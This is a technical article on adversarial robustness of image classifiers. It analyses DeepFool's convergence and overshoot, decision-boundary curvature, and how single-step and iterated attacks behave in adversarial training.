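How wrong the prediction can be depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that it changes by at most β per unit of distance. Along a step of length s, the margin starts out falling at the rate ‖∇m‖₂. At distance t from the start, its slope has drifted from that starting value by at most βt. Adding up the drift from 0 to s gives βs²/2. The linear model predicts a margin of exactly zero at the end of the step, so the true margin there satisfies

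|m(xₜ₊₁)| ≤ βs²/2

The next Newton step is this margin divided by the new gradient norm. If the norm never drops below ζ, then

next step ≤ βs²/(2ζ)

The steps are therefore certain to shrink once s is below 2ζ/β, and they soon shrink very fast. If one step is half of 2ζ/β, the next three are at most 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 of 2ζ/β. This may be one reason why DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps to fool a network in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Another possible reason is that DeepFool stops at the first wrong label, so a step that goes much too far also ends the run early.

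Many image classifiers have no finite β because they use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The margin is therefore linear within each patch of input space, and its gradient jumps at the edges between patches. Suppose the margin is 1 at the start and falls at rate 1 for half a unit, then at rate 0.25. The first step has length 1 and leaves a margin of 0.375. The second has length 1.5 and lands on the boundary, at 2.5, because it stays within one patch.

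For such functions, the argument above still gives a weaker bound. If the slope never differs from its starting value by more than c during the step, the margin left over is at most cs. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) considers functions with kinks and notes that one can still prove convergence by a constant factor per step, given a weak form of differentiability and an extra bound on the constants. This is much slower than the squaring above.

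### Landing short and landing far

The bound limits the size of the error but does not determine its sign. The step lands short of the boundary if the margin falls more and more slowly along the path, and beyond it if the margin falls faster and faster. Two examples along a straight line show how much the consequences differ.

In the first case, the margin at distance t is e^(−t) − e^(−1), so the boundary is at t = 1. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so β = 1, and its magnitude is at least 0.368, so ζ = 0.368.

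| Position | Margin | Next step | Bound on that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | – |
| 0.632 | 0.164 | 0.308 | 0.543 |
| 0.940 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.129 |
| 0.998 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 | 0.0046 |

The attack gets within 0.2% of the boundary in three steps, but in exact arithmetic it never crosses, and the label stays correct. This curve lies above each of its tangents, so each step, which follows a tangent to zero, stops short of the boundary.

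In the second example, the margin is 1 − 0.2t − 0.8t², and the boundary is again at t = 1. The slope at the start is only 0.2, so the predicted distance is 1/0.2 = 5. At t = 5 the margin is −20 instead of the predicted 0, and this error equals the bound βs²/2 with β = 1.6 and s = 5. The first step of 5 is 20 times the guarantee's threshold, 2ζ/β = 0.25.

DeepFool stops at t = 5 because the label there is wrong, and it returns a distance five times too large. Further Newton steps would bring the point back towards the boundary, to t = 2.56, 1.45, 1.07 and 1.002, but DeepFool does not take them. It would do worse if the wrong-label region ended at t = 3, because it would jump over the region and continue from t = 5.

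To reduce this kind of overshoot, Polyak and Tremba replace the Newton step with one of length ‖∇m‖₂/β whenever ‖∇m‖₂² is smaller than βm. This step is short where the slope is small. In the second example it gives the positions 0.125, 0.375, 0.875 and 1.008, so the attack crosses in four steps and ends less than 1% too far out. However, the rule requires β, which nobody knows for a real network. They also describe a version that starts with a guess for β and shortens the steps whenever they make too little progress.

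### The 2% overshoot factor

DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to fix cases like the first example. This moves the point from 0.998 to 1.018, where the label is wrong, but it would move a point at 0.940 only to 0.959, where the label is still right. The extra 2% is therefore enough once the Newton steps have covered about 98% of the distance, which they do quickly in a case like this.

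The CleverHans code tests the image without the factor and multiplies by 1.02 only after the loop has finished, although its documentation describes the factor as "a termination criterion to prevent vanishing updates". To keep the loop from running forever, the code adds 0.00001 to the score gap before computing each step and stops after 50 steps. In the first example, the added 0.00001 is enough to carry the fourth step across the boundary.

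The factor makes the perturbation 2% longer. CleverHans applies it to every image, including those that had already crossed, so the second example would end at 5.1 instead of 5. This hardly matters when testing only whether an adversarial example exists, but it adds a small, systematic error to a measurement of distance. A tester can remove this error, along with any larger excess, with a line search, which tries shorter multiples of the same perturbation to find where the label changes and needs no more gradients.

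### What a convergence proof can promise

*Revisiting DeepFool* (Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives a condition under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary. For a two-class model with a gradient norm of at least ζ and a boundary point within distance ε of the image, the condition is ε < (ζ/β)².

This condition cannot be right as printed, because the left side is a distance and the right side is a squared distance. Storing pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes it 255 times easier to satisfy, even though the network and DeepFool's steps are the same. The proof in the appendix uses a different condition, βε/ζ² < 1. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes this one 1,000 times easier to satisfy, and again the steps do not change. The proof also has a wrong sign in the update and a wrong index in one inequality, and it assumes without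 justification that the steps stay inside the region where the other assumptions hold.

The idea behind the proof is sound, since it rests on the two inequalities derived above. Polyak and Tremba give a correct condition:

β · m(x₀) / (2ζ²) < 1

The units cancel here, so rescaling the pixels or the logits changes nothing. The region where β and ζ hold must also be large enough to contain all the steps. If both requirements hold, the steps converge to a boundary point, and the bound on the margin, written as a fraction of 2ζ²/β, is squared at each step.

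The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first example above, its left side is about 2.3, and the steps still converge. The condition is mainly useful for showing what makes the prediction unreliable: a large margin, a gradient that is small somewhere on the way to the boundary, or a gradient that changes quickly.

Convergence also does not guarantee that the boundary point is the nearest one. Suppose an image is at the origin of a plane with coordinates u and v, and the margin is 1 − v − 2u². The gradient at the origin lies along the v axis, so DeepFool's first step goes to (0, 1), where the margin is exactly zero and the path meets the boundary at a right angle. But the boundary curves back towards the image on both sides, and its nearest points, at u = ±0.61, v = 0.25, are only 0.66 away. The one-gradient prediction of 1 is exact along the v axis but overstates the distance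 to the nearest boundary point by about half.

Brau and colleagues bound this second kind of error. They follow the first gradient in a straight line until the line meets the boundary. For smooth classifiers, they prove that the distance found this way is at most about 1.46 times the true distance if the image is close enough to the boundary. In their derivation, "close enough" means within about 0.13ζ/β, with β and ζ taken over a whole band around the boundary. That is about a fifteenth of 2ζ/β, the step length below which Newton steps are sure to shrink. Over a wide range of distances, an attack can therefore be heading for the boundary with no guarantee that it is heading for a nearby part of the boundary. The theorem does not cover DeepFool, which may end some way past the boundary.

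### How far off DeepFool is on real networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about 4 to 25 times shorter than FGSM's in the L2 norm, depending on the network. Some of that gap arose because they gave FGSM one budget for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, so most images received a bigger change than they needed. FGSM's sign step also suits the L-infinity norm better than L2. When they measured both attacks in L-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times smaller.

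Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues tested how close DeepFool's perturbations come to the minimum size. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, and multiplied each perturbation by factors between 0.2 and 1. The share that fooled the network fell sharply near 0.9, so one could often shorten a perturbation by up to a tenth and still fool the network. If the perturbations ended on the boundary, the share would collapse just below 1. The 2% factor alone cannot explain the difference, as it would put the fall at 0.98.

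They then added a line search to DeepFool on four other networks. All the lengths in the table are in L2. The last column gives the lengths from SuperDeepFool with a line search. SuperDeepFool is their own attack, which also corrects the perturbation's direction.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
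| Adversarial training, first network | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, second network | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial training, third network | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15 to 19%. It made almost no difference to four other minimum-norm attacks on the same networks, partly because two of them already include such a search. On the ordinary network, stopping at the boundary shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 0.03 and a better direction shortened them by at least another 0.07, so overshooting was a smaller problem than the choice of direction. On the third adversarially trained network, overshooting was the larger problem.

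These results come from the designers of a competing attack, but in a separate comparison on the same type of ordinary network, three attacks from other groups also found smaller perturbations than DeepFool. Their medians were 0.10 or 0.11, compared with 0.26 for DeepFool.

We can also check the perturbation's direction without comparing it to another attack's. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, since otherwise sliding the path's end along the boundary would shorten it. The perturbation should therefore be parallel to the margin's gradient at its end point, with a cosine of 1 between them. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 (an angle of 82°) on ResNet-18 and 0.21 (78°) on WRN-28-10, a larger network.

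They took these gradients where DeepFool stopped, which is often past the boundary, so the excess length may explain part of the mismatch. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the cosines still did not cluster around 1 when they shrank the ResNet-18 perturbations back to the boundary before computing them.

If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean the boundary was at 21% of DeepFool's distance. The shortest perturbations found on WRN-28-10 are between a third and a half as long as DeepFool's, depending on the comparison. Unless all the attacks missed much shorter ones, the boundary must curve considerably over that distance.

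DeepFool's error varies widely between networks, so a tester can't reliably rank networks by their DeepFool distances. On a robust network for MNIST digits, DeepFool's median perturbation was 5.31, and it failed on 6.6% of the images. ALMA, a slower attack, fooled the network on every image with a median perturbation of 1.26. This result resembles the second one-dimensional example, but it doesn't show whether DeepFool's steps went too far or in a poor direction.

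A comparison of two versions of ResNet-18 shows how this can mislead. One version had max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, and the other did not. Measured with DeepFool, the median distance to the boundary was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it, which would make the network with pooling more than twice as robust. With the five other attacks that Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues tried, the increase was only 21 to 56%. Most of the increase measured with DeepFool came from the attack doing worse on the network with pooling.

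The same doubt applies to studies that follow one network through training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used the length of DeepFool's perturbation as the distance to the boundary. They found that the average distance fell during ordinary training after the first pass over the data. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and retried until it succeeded. They acknowledge that the end point need not lie on the boundary and that the length is an upper bound. The trend is probably real, since they saw it in several networks and on three data sets. But training also changes how the margin curves between an image and the boundary, which changes DeepFool's excess length. Part of the decline could therefore come from DeepFool's predictions improving while the boundary stayed where it was. Repeating the measurement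 with a line search and a more accurate attack would show how much of the decline has this cause.

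## How curved boundaries are and what that does to a straight path

Put an image at the origin of a plane, with the nearest boundary point one unit above it at (0, 1). An attack that moves straight up crosses the boundary after 1 unit. An attack that sets off at 45° has further to go, and how much further depends on how the boundary bends. Close to (0, 1), a parabola is a good model of a smooth boundary:

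v = 1 − κu²/2

Here u is the sideways position, v is the height and κ is the curvature of the boundary at (0, 1). If κ is positive, the boundary bends back towards the image on both sides. If κ is negative, it bends away. On the 45° path u and v are equal, so call both of them s. The distance travelled is s√2, and the path reaches the boundary when

κs²/2 + s − 1 = 0, which gives s = (√(1 + 2κ) − 1) / κ

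For a flat boundary, the equation reduces to s = 1, and the path crosses at √2, or 1.41. With κ = 0.5, s is 0.83 and the path crosses at 1.17. With κ = −0.5, the square root is zero and s is 2, so the path touches the boundary at 2.83 without crossing it. If κ is below −0.5, the equation has no real solution, and the path misses the boundary however long the step is.

By the same algebra, a path at any other angle θ to the shortest route misses the boundary if κ is below −cot²θ/2.

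| Angle to the shortest path | Flat boundary | κ = 0.5 | κ = −0.5 | Misses if κ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.10 | −3.8 |
| 37° | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.51 | −0.88 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.83 (touches) | −0.5 |
| 70° | 2.92 | 1.49 | misses | −0.07 |

The second row describes a typical sign step, at about 37° to the gradient, from an image whose gradient points along the shortest path.

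Bending away can do far more harm than bending back can do good, because there is no limit on how sharply the boundary can bend away. When it bends back, (0, 1) can be the nearest boundary point only if κ is at most 1, since a sharper bend would bring the boundary inside the circle of radius 1 around the image. The earlier example with margin 1 − v − 2u² has κ = 4 at (0, 1), so its nearest boundary points lie off to the sides.

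If the nearest boundary point is at distance d instead of 1, all the crossing distances are multiplied by d, and κd replaces κ. A boundary 0.1 away with a curvature of −5 therefore affects a 45° path in the same way as a boundary 1 away with a curvature of −0.5. A tester needs to know both the distance and the curvature to predict whether a straight path will work.

### Principal curvatures and their signs

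In the plane there is one sideways direction. For a CIFAR-10 image there are 3,071, all at right angles to each other and to the shortest path. To find the curvature in one of them, slice the boundary with the plane that contains that direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin m, the curvature in a sideways direction v of length 1 is

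κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇m‖₂

The principal curvatures are the values of κ(v) along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of largest and smallest curvature. Their average is the mean curvature. The curvature in any other sideways direction is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by the squares of the direction's components. Suppose that 10 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 5 and the rest are zero. The curvature in a random sideways direction is then about 0.016 on average, so the boundary is almost flat for an attack that strays that way, but it has a curvature of 5 for an attack that strays along one of the ten curved directions.

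The formula also connects curvature with the error of a Newton step. If, as before, the gradient changes at a rate of at most β and its norm is at least ζ, no curvature of the boundary can exceed β/ζ in size. The boundary can therefore bend sharply only where the gradient changes quickly or is small.

The sign depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting the correct class's logit from the other class's changes the sign of H, so the minus sign in the formula must be dropped. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, subtract the wrong class from the correct one and state that positive curvature means bending towards the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, give the formula without the minus sign and do not specify the order of the classes. The preprint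 of that work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), includes an algorithm that subtracts the image's own class from the other one, so positive again means towards the image. One table in the preprint has the signs reversed, but the text and the algorithm are consistent with each other.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, use the same convention. They explain that when the curvature is positive, a smaller change is enough to cross the boundary. One inequality in their definition is reversed, but their proof uses the correct version.

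### Distances in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary is from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. They did this for two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

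The table shows how many of the 100 images ResNet-50 still labeled correctly after a change of a given L2 length in the first or tenth direction. Paiton and colleagues report each count multiplied by the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so dividing by that accuracy recovers the count.

| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
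|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The typical distance is a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. In the ordinary network, moving along even the tenth direction leads to a wrong label within a distance of 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images.

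A single flat boundary is unlikely to produce this pattern. If a flat boundary is a distance d away, a path whose direction has cosine c with the shortest path crosses it after a distance d/c. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so ten such directions can all cross within 0.25 only if d is at most 0.079. But for at least 43 of the images, the tenth direction crosses within 0.25 and the shortest change found is longer than 0.1. Unless the search missed much shorter changes on all 43, the boundary bends towards these images in some directions, or boundaries with several other classes lie close by. Both probably contribute. Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes around a typical image, and adversarial training increased the variety of these classes for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50.

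They also tested the space between the 50 directions by drawing 100 random directions in subspaces of growing size and locating the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, which they take as evidence that wrong labels fill large, continuous regions near the image rather than isolated pockets. In some slices, though, the boundary was much further away between two of the directions than along either of them, so an attack that averages two good directions can end up with a worse one. This was less of a problem in the adversarially trained network.

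The sampled distances probably make the boundary look closer than it is, because Paiton and colleagues left out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. On the MNIST digits, where most pixels are close to black or white, they discarded about 90% of the directions in six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search also found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions.

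### Measured curvatures

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at ten boundary points per image for 50 of the CIFAR-10 images. In a ReLU network, H is zero inside each linear patch, so the formula would give zero curvature almost everywhere on the boundary. They therefore trained ResNet-50 networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

Every boundary point examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the ordinary network, the mean curvature close to images tended to be negative, so the boundary bends away on average. Curvatures were larger in magnitude at boundary points between an image and its adversarial example than at points between two test images. They were also larger within the subspace of adversarial directions than in random subspaces.

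A repeat on the WideResNet gave similar results, but it covered only ten images and eight directions. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy does. That conclusion is reasonable for the two related architectures and two sets of small images they tested, with a single training run per CIFAR-10 network, but it may not hold for ImageNet photographs or other types of network. They publish the curvatures only as plots, so the values of κd needed to settle the 45° question for a typical image are not available.

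Fawzi and colleagues had found the same negative bias eight years earlier. They computed the principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two older networks, LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, and more of the rest were negative than positive. Once the signs in the preprint's table are corrected, the mean curvature is negative for 97% of unaltered images on LeNet and 94% on NiN. An adversarial example lies on the other side of the boundary, where the same bend counts as positive. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference in sign to detect adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, as long as the changes to the images were very small.

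They also found that the strongly curved directions are partly the same from image to image. They collected 200 such directions from 100 training images and measured how much of a DeepFool perturbation lies in their span. On LeNet, the part in the span had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise. The span covers 6.5% of the dimensions but contains about 41% of the perturbation's squared length.

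This weakens an argument in the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), which attributes the success of attacks that linearise the boundary to the boundary's low mean curvature. Large positive and negative curvatures cancel in a mean. A low mean also mainly helps an attack that strays in a random direction, whereas real attacks move disproportionately in the directions where the boundary bends most.

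Some of those bends help the attacker. In their study of universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for directions in which the boundary bends towards many images at once. Using 100 images, they found a small set of such directions for LeNet. Random combinations of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. The mean curvature can still be negative, because it averages over all 3,071 sideways directions and a few with strongly positive curvature barely change it.

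### Which earlier estimates were wrong

Paiton and colleagues dispute the formulas behind these older measurements. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius. The formula in Fawzi and colleagues' papers uses the matrix P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where F is the difference between the two logits, to separate directions along the boundary from the direction perpendicular to it. This is correct only if the gradient has length 1. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the true curvature is 0.1, the average error was about 150,000.

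The mistake could matter in practice. If the gradient's norm is 10, P multiplies the perpendicular component by −99 instead of 0. The average curvature then gives the second derivative along the gradient a weight of 99², or 9,801, while all 3,071 sideways directions together get 3,071. The result would mostly describe how the margin changes along the path to the boundary, rather than how the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed the right values, for example if their code normalised the gradient. The new measurements confirm the negative bias, but the sizes of the older curvatures are doubtful.

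Their criticism of a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is less convincing. The formula divides the gradient by its length first, and is equivalent to the definition of κ(v) above except for the sign convention. In all nine sphere tests, its average error was exactly 1/(nr) for n dimensions and radius r. This error would result if all the real curvatures were correct and the list contained one extra zero for the perpendicular direction. With 3,072 dimensions, an extra zero makes almost no difference.

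### How adversarial training flattens the boundary

Paiton and colleagues found that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a flatter boundary than the ordinary one, both between test images and close to adversarial examples. The flattening was greater close to the images. The difference between the networks was smaller in random subspaces, where even the ordinary network's boundary is nearly flat.

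This supports an earlier result on a related quantity, the second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more passes over the CIFAR-10 data, using adversarial examples from DeepFool. At the 100 test images measured, these derivatives were much smaller after the extra training. Slices through the boundary also looked flatter.

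The loss can be curved even when the boundary is flat. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, but the matrix of second derivatives of its cross-entropy loss is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the gradient of the margin. All of that curvature lies along the gradient and comes from the softmax. During the extra training of the ResNet-18, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature in the loss rose from 0.43 to 0.90. It would be 1 for the linear classifier. The increase suggests that the network became closer to linear and that much of the remaining curvature in the loss came from the softmax.

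Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have a flat loss without showing them adversarial examples, to test whether flatness causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Their method penalises the change in the loss gradient over a short step in the direction of the gradient's sign. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255, from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Flattening therefore accounts for much of adversarial training's gain, at least against this attack. On a larger network, running PGD for 100 steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, and an attack that uses no gradients did no better, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from gradients that are useless to an attacker.

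*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) develops this idea by penalising a provable upper limit on curvature. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the network's limit is the sum of its layers' limits. For such networks, a tester could obtain a safe value for β, the constant required for Polyak and Tremba's step rule, although this value may be much larger than necessary.

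Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) report in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that robust networks learn more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. They judge complexity from sets of neighbouring data points and do not measure curvature, so their result may be compatible with the findings above. A boundary that stays away from every image may have to wind more between the classes and still be flatter on the scale of an attack. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure a third property, the boundary's total size near the data. Their convolutional networks with smaller boundaries tended to be more accurate on unaltered images.

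### Where a long straight step works

On a flattened network, one long step does almost as well as many short ones. The table shows the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 before and after the extra training on adversarial examples, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Robust accuracy (%) | FGSM (one step) | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
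| After | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

A tester who used only FGSM would overestimate the original network's robustness by almost 38 points and the flattened network's by about 4. The tester would still rank the two networks correctly, but would measure a gap of 23 points between them instead of nearly 57.

Besides curvature, the length of the step contributes to this difference. A sign step of 4/255 has an L2 length of 0.87. If the ResNet-18 resembles the networks that Paiton and colleagues measured, that is about eight times the distance from the image to the boundary before the extra training and roughly equal to it afterwards. The gradient at the image is a poor guide that far away, even if the boundary bends only gently. A shorter step might have fooled the original network on more images.

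Ordinary networks therefore need attacks that correct their direction repeatedly. The parabola with κ = −0.5, whose margin is 1 − v + u²/4, shows how much one correction can achieve. If an attack starts at 45° and recomputes the gradient after half a unit, at (0.35, 0.35), the direction that reduces the margin fastest now points up and slightly back towards the centre. One Newton step then leads to (0.24, 1.01), which is practically on the boundary, with a margin of only 0.003. This point is 1.04 from the image, whereas the uncorrected path first touches the boundary at 2.83.

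An attack that looks for the shortest change also needs such corrections on adversarially trained networks. If the boundary is flatter but also further away, κd may be unchanged, and a straight path at the same angle then does no better relative to the distance. In the earlier comparison, DeepFool's perturbations were 2.1 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network and 1.3 to 1.9 times as long on the three adversarially trained ones, so how much adversarial training helps a straight path varies. After catastrophic overfitting, long steps can jump over the wrong-label region.

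Low curvature alone also does not make a network robust. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easily a classifier is fooled depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. A linear classifier, for example, has a flat boundary, but FGSM fools it easily.

A tester can check whether a network suits long steps by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away, as the penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does. This takes only two backward passes. The margin's gradient works better for this check than the gradient of cross-entropy, which changes along the path even for a linear classifier. If the margin's gradient has changed a lot after a tenth of the planned step, the attack needs shorter steps.

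## One large step against many small steps

With the same perturbation budget, Dong and colleagues fooled the Inception v3 network on 72.3% of images using a single FGSM step and on 100% using iterated steps. A single large step can fail because the gradient changes direction along the way, making the initial direction a poor choice at any step length. It can also overshoot a region that the network misclassifies, in which case a shorter step in the same direction would have worked.

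### When the gradient turns

Take an input with two coordinates, a and b, and let the margin be

m = 1 − 0.5a − b²

The original image is at (0, 0) and the L2 budget is 1. The attack starts at a random point, (0, 0.05), and takes normalised gradient steps. The margin falls fastest in the direction (0.5, 2b), which is 11° from the a axis at the start and turns towards the b axis as b grows.

One step of length 1 goes to (0.98, 0.25), slightly outside the budget, and projection moves it back to (0.97, 0.24). The margin there is 0.46, so the point is still classified correctly. A different step length would not help, because the boundary is 1.73 away along this line, far beyond the budget.

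Now let the attack take steps of 0.25 and recompute the gradient after each one.

| Steps taken | Position (a, b) | Margin | Angle of the next step to the a axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.05) | 1.00 | 11° |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.10) | 0.87 | 22° |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.19) | 0.72 | 37° |
| 3 | (0.68, 0.34) | 0.54 | 54° |
| 4 | (0.82, 0.54) | 0.29 | 65° |
| 5 | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.21 | 69° |
| 7 | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.09 | 72° |
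| 9 | (0.53, 0.85) | 0.01 | 74° |
| 10 | (0.48, 0.88) | −0.01 | – |

After four steps, the attack has travelled the same distance as the single long step, but the margin is 0.29 instead of 0.46 because the attack recomputes the gradient between steps.

The rest of the gain comes from moving along the edge of the allowed disc. From the fifth step on, every step leaves the disc, and projection brings the point back to the edge. The fifth step crosses the boundary, at (0.93, 0.77), but projection returns the point to the side with the right label. Each step and its projection together move the point around the edge, which raises b and lowers a. The projected point crosses the boundary on the tenth step, after losing almost half of the progress along a that it made in the first four.

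The random start matters too. At (0, 0) the gradient has no b component, so an attack that starts there moves along the a axis to (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5, and stays there however many steps it takes.

### When the step jumps over the wrong label

Suppose instead that the gradient keeps its direction, and that the label along this ray is wrong only between 30% and 60% of the way to the edge of the budget. A full step jumps over this region, but the second of four quarter steps lands in it, at 50%. If the attack stays on the ray and each step is shorter than the region's width of 30%, at least one step is certain to land in the region. The attack also has to check the label after every step, since it might otherwise pass through the region and report only its last position.

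In this case a single step of half the length would work, so many steps aren't necessary. A tester can therefore tell the two failures apart by checking the model's labels at many points along the FGSM direction, which takes no further gradients. If the model misclassifies any of these points, the step was too long. If it misclassifies none of them but an iterated attack succeeds, the direction was wrong.

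### Measuring the jump

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, turned this check into a measure called distortion. They take the images that a network labels correctly both unaltered and after a full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of these images for which

label(x + kε · sign(∇ₓJ)) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1

They estimate it by trying k = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

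They used the measure to study catastrophic overfitting, mainly in fast adversarial training. This method picks a random point within the budget, takes one sign step of length 1.25ε from it, and trains on the result. They trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) with a budget of 8/255.

At epoch 22 the network's accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed and distortion appeared. Between epochs 45 and 72 the distortion disappeared and the robustness returned, but it then collapsed again and never recovered. Kim and colleagues also recorded epoch 71 batch by batch. After about 240 batches, accuracy under PGD fell rapidly towards 0% while accuracy under FGSM rose. The squared length of the loss gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. PGD's changes to the images became smaller on average, which suggests that it was finding adversarial examples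 well inside the budget.

Distortion rises at the same time as robustness collapses partly because of how distortion is defined. An image counts towards distortion only if a smaller change fools the network, so a network with high distortion cannot be robust. An attempt to remove these thin regions provides stronger evidence that they drive the collapse.

### Choosing a length for each image

Kim and colleagues kept the single-step direction but chose the step length separately for each training image. Their method divides the step into c equal parts and checks the network's label at the end of each part. It trains on the nearest point with a wrong label, or on the full step if there is none. If the network already mislabels the starting point, it trains on the unaltered image. The checks need only forward passes, so they take little computation.

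The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for c = 3 and three other kinds of training. The PGD attack used for testing had 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Length chosen per image | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| Two-step PGD training | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
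| Seven-step PGD training | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

A tester who used only FGSM would rank the collapsed network far above the others. It even labels FGSM images correctly more often than unaltered ones.

The remedy helped prevent the collapse by fitting the length to each image. It also weakened the training attacks, because the network mislabels most images early in training, so the chosen lengths start near zero and grow. But when Kim and colleagues gave every image in an epoch the same budget, equal to the average length their method had chosen for that epoch, the network still collapsed.

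The method is less effective for training robust networks. It did slightly worse than two-step PGD training, which took only 36 minutes longer, and on the harder Tiny ImageNet data set it reached 7.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 8.0%. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) tuned it for each budget and data set they tried, but it did not always prevent the collapse. The small number of checks is a likely weakness, because with c = 3, a region that covers less than a third of the step can lie between two of them.

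In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence of thin regions. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which move the image the opposite way. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this resistance to particular step lengths epsilon overfitting.

Their remedy estimates where the loss peaks along the step. At the start, the loss rises along the sign direction at a rate of ‖g‖₁, where g is its gradient. Suppose the rate is 10 at the start and 6 after a step of 2. If it keeps falling evenly, it reaches zero at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so 5 is the best length. In general, for a step of length α and a new gradient g′,

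best length = α / (1 − sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

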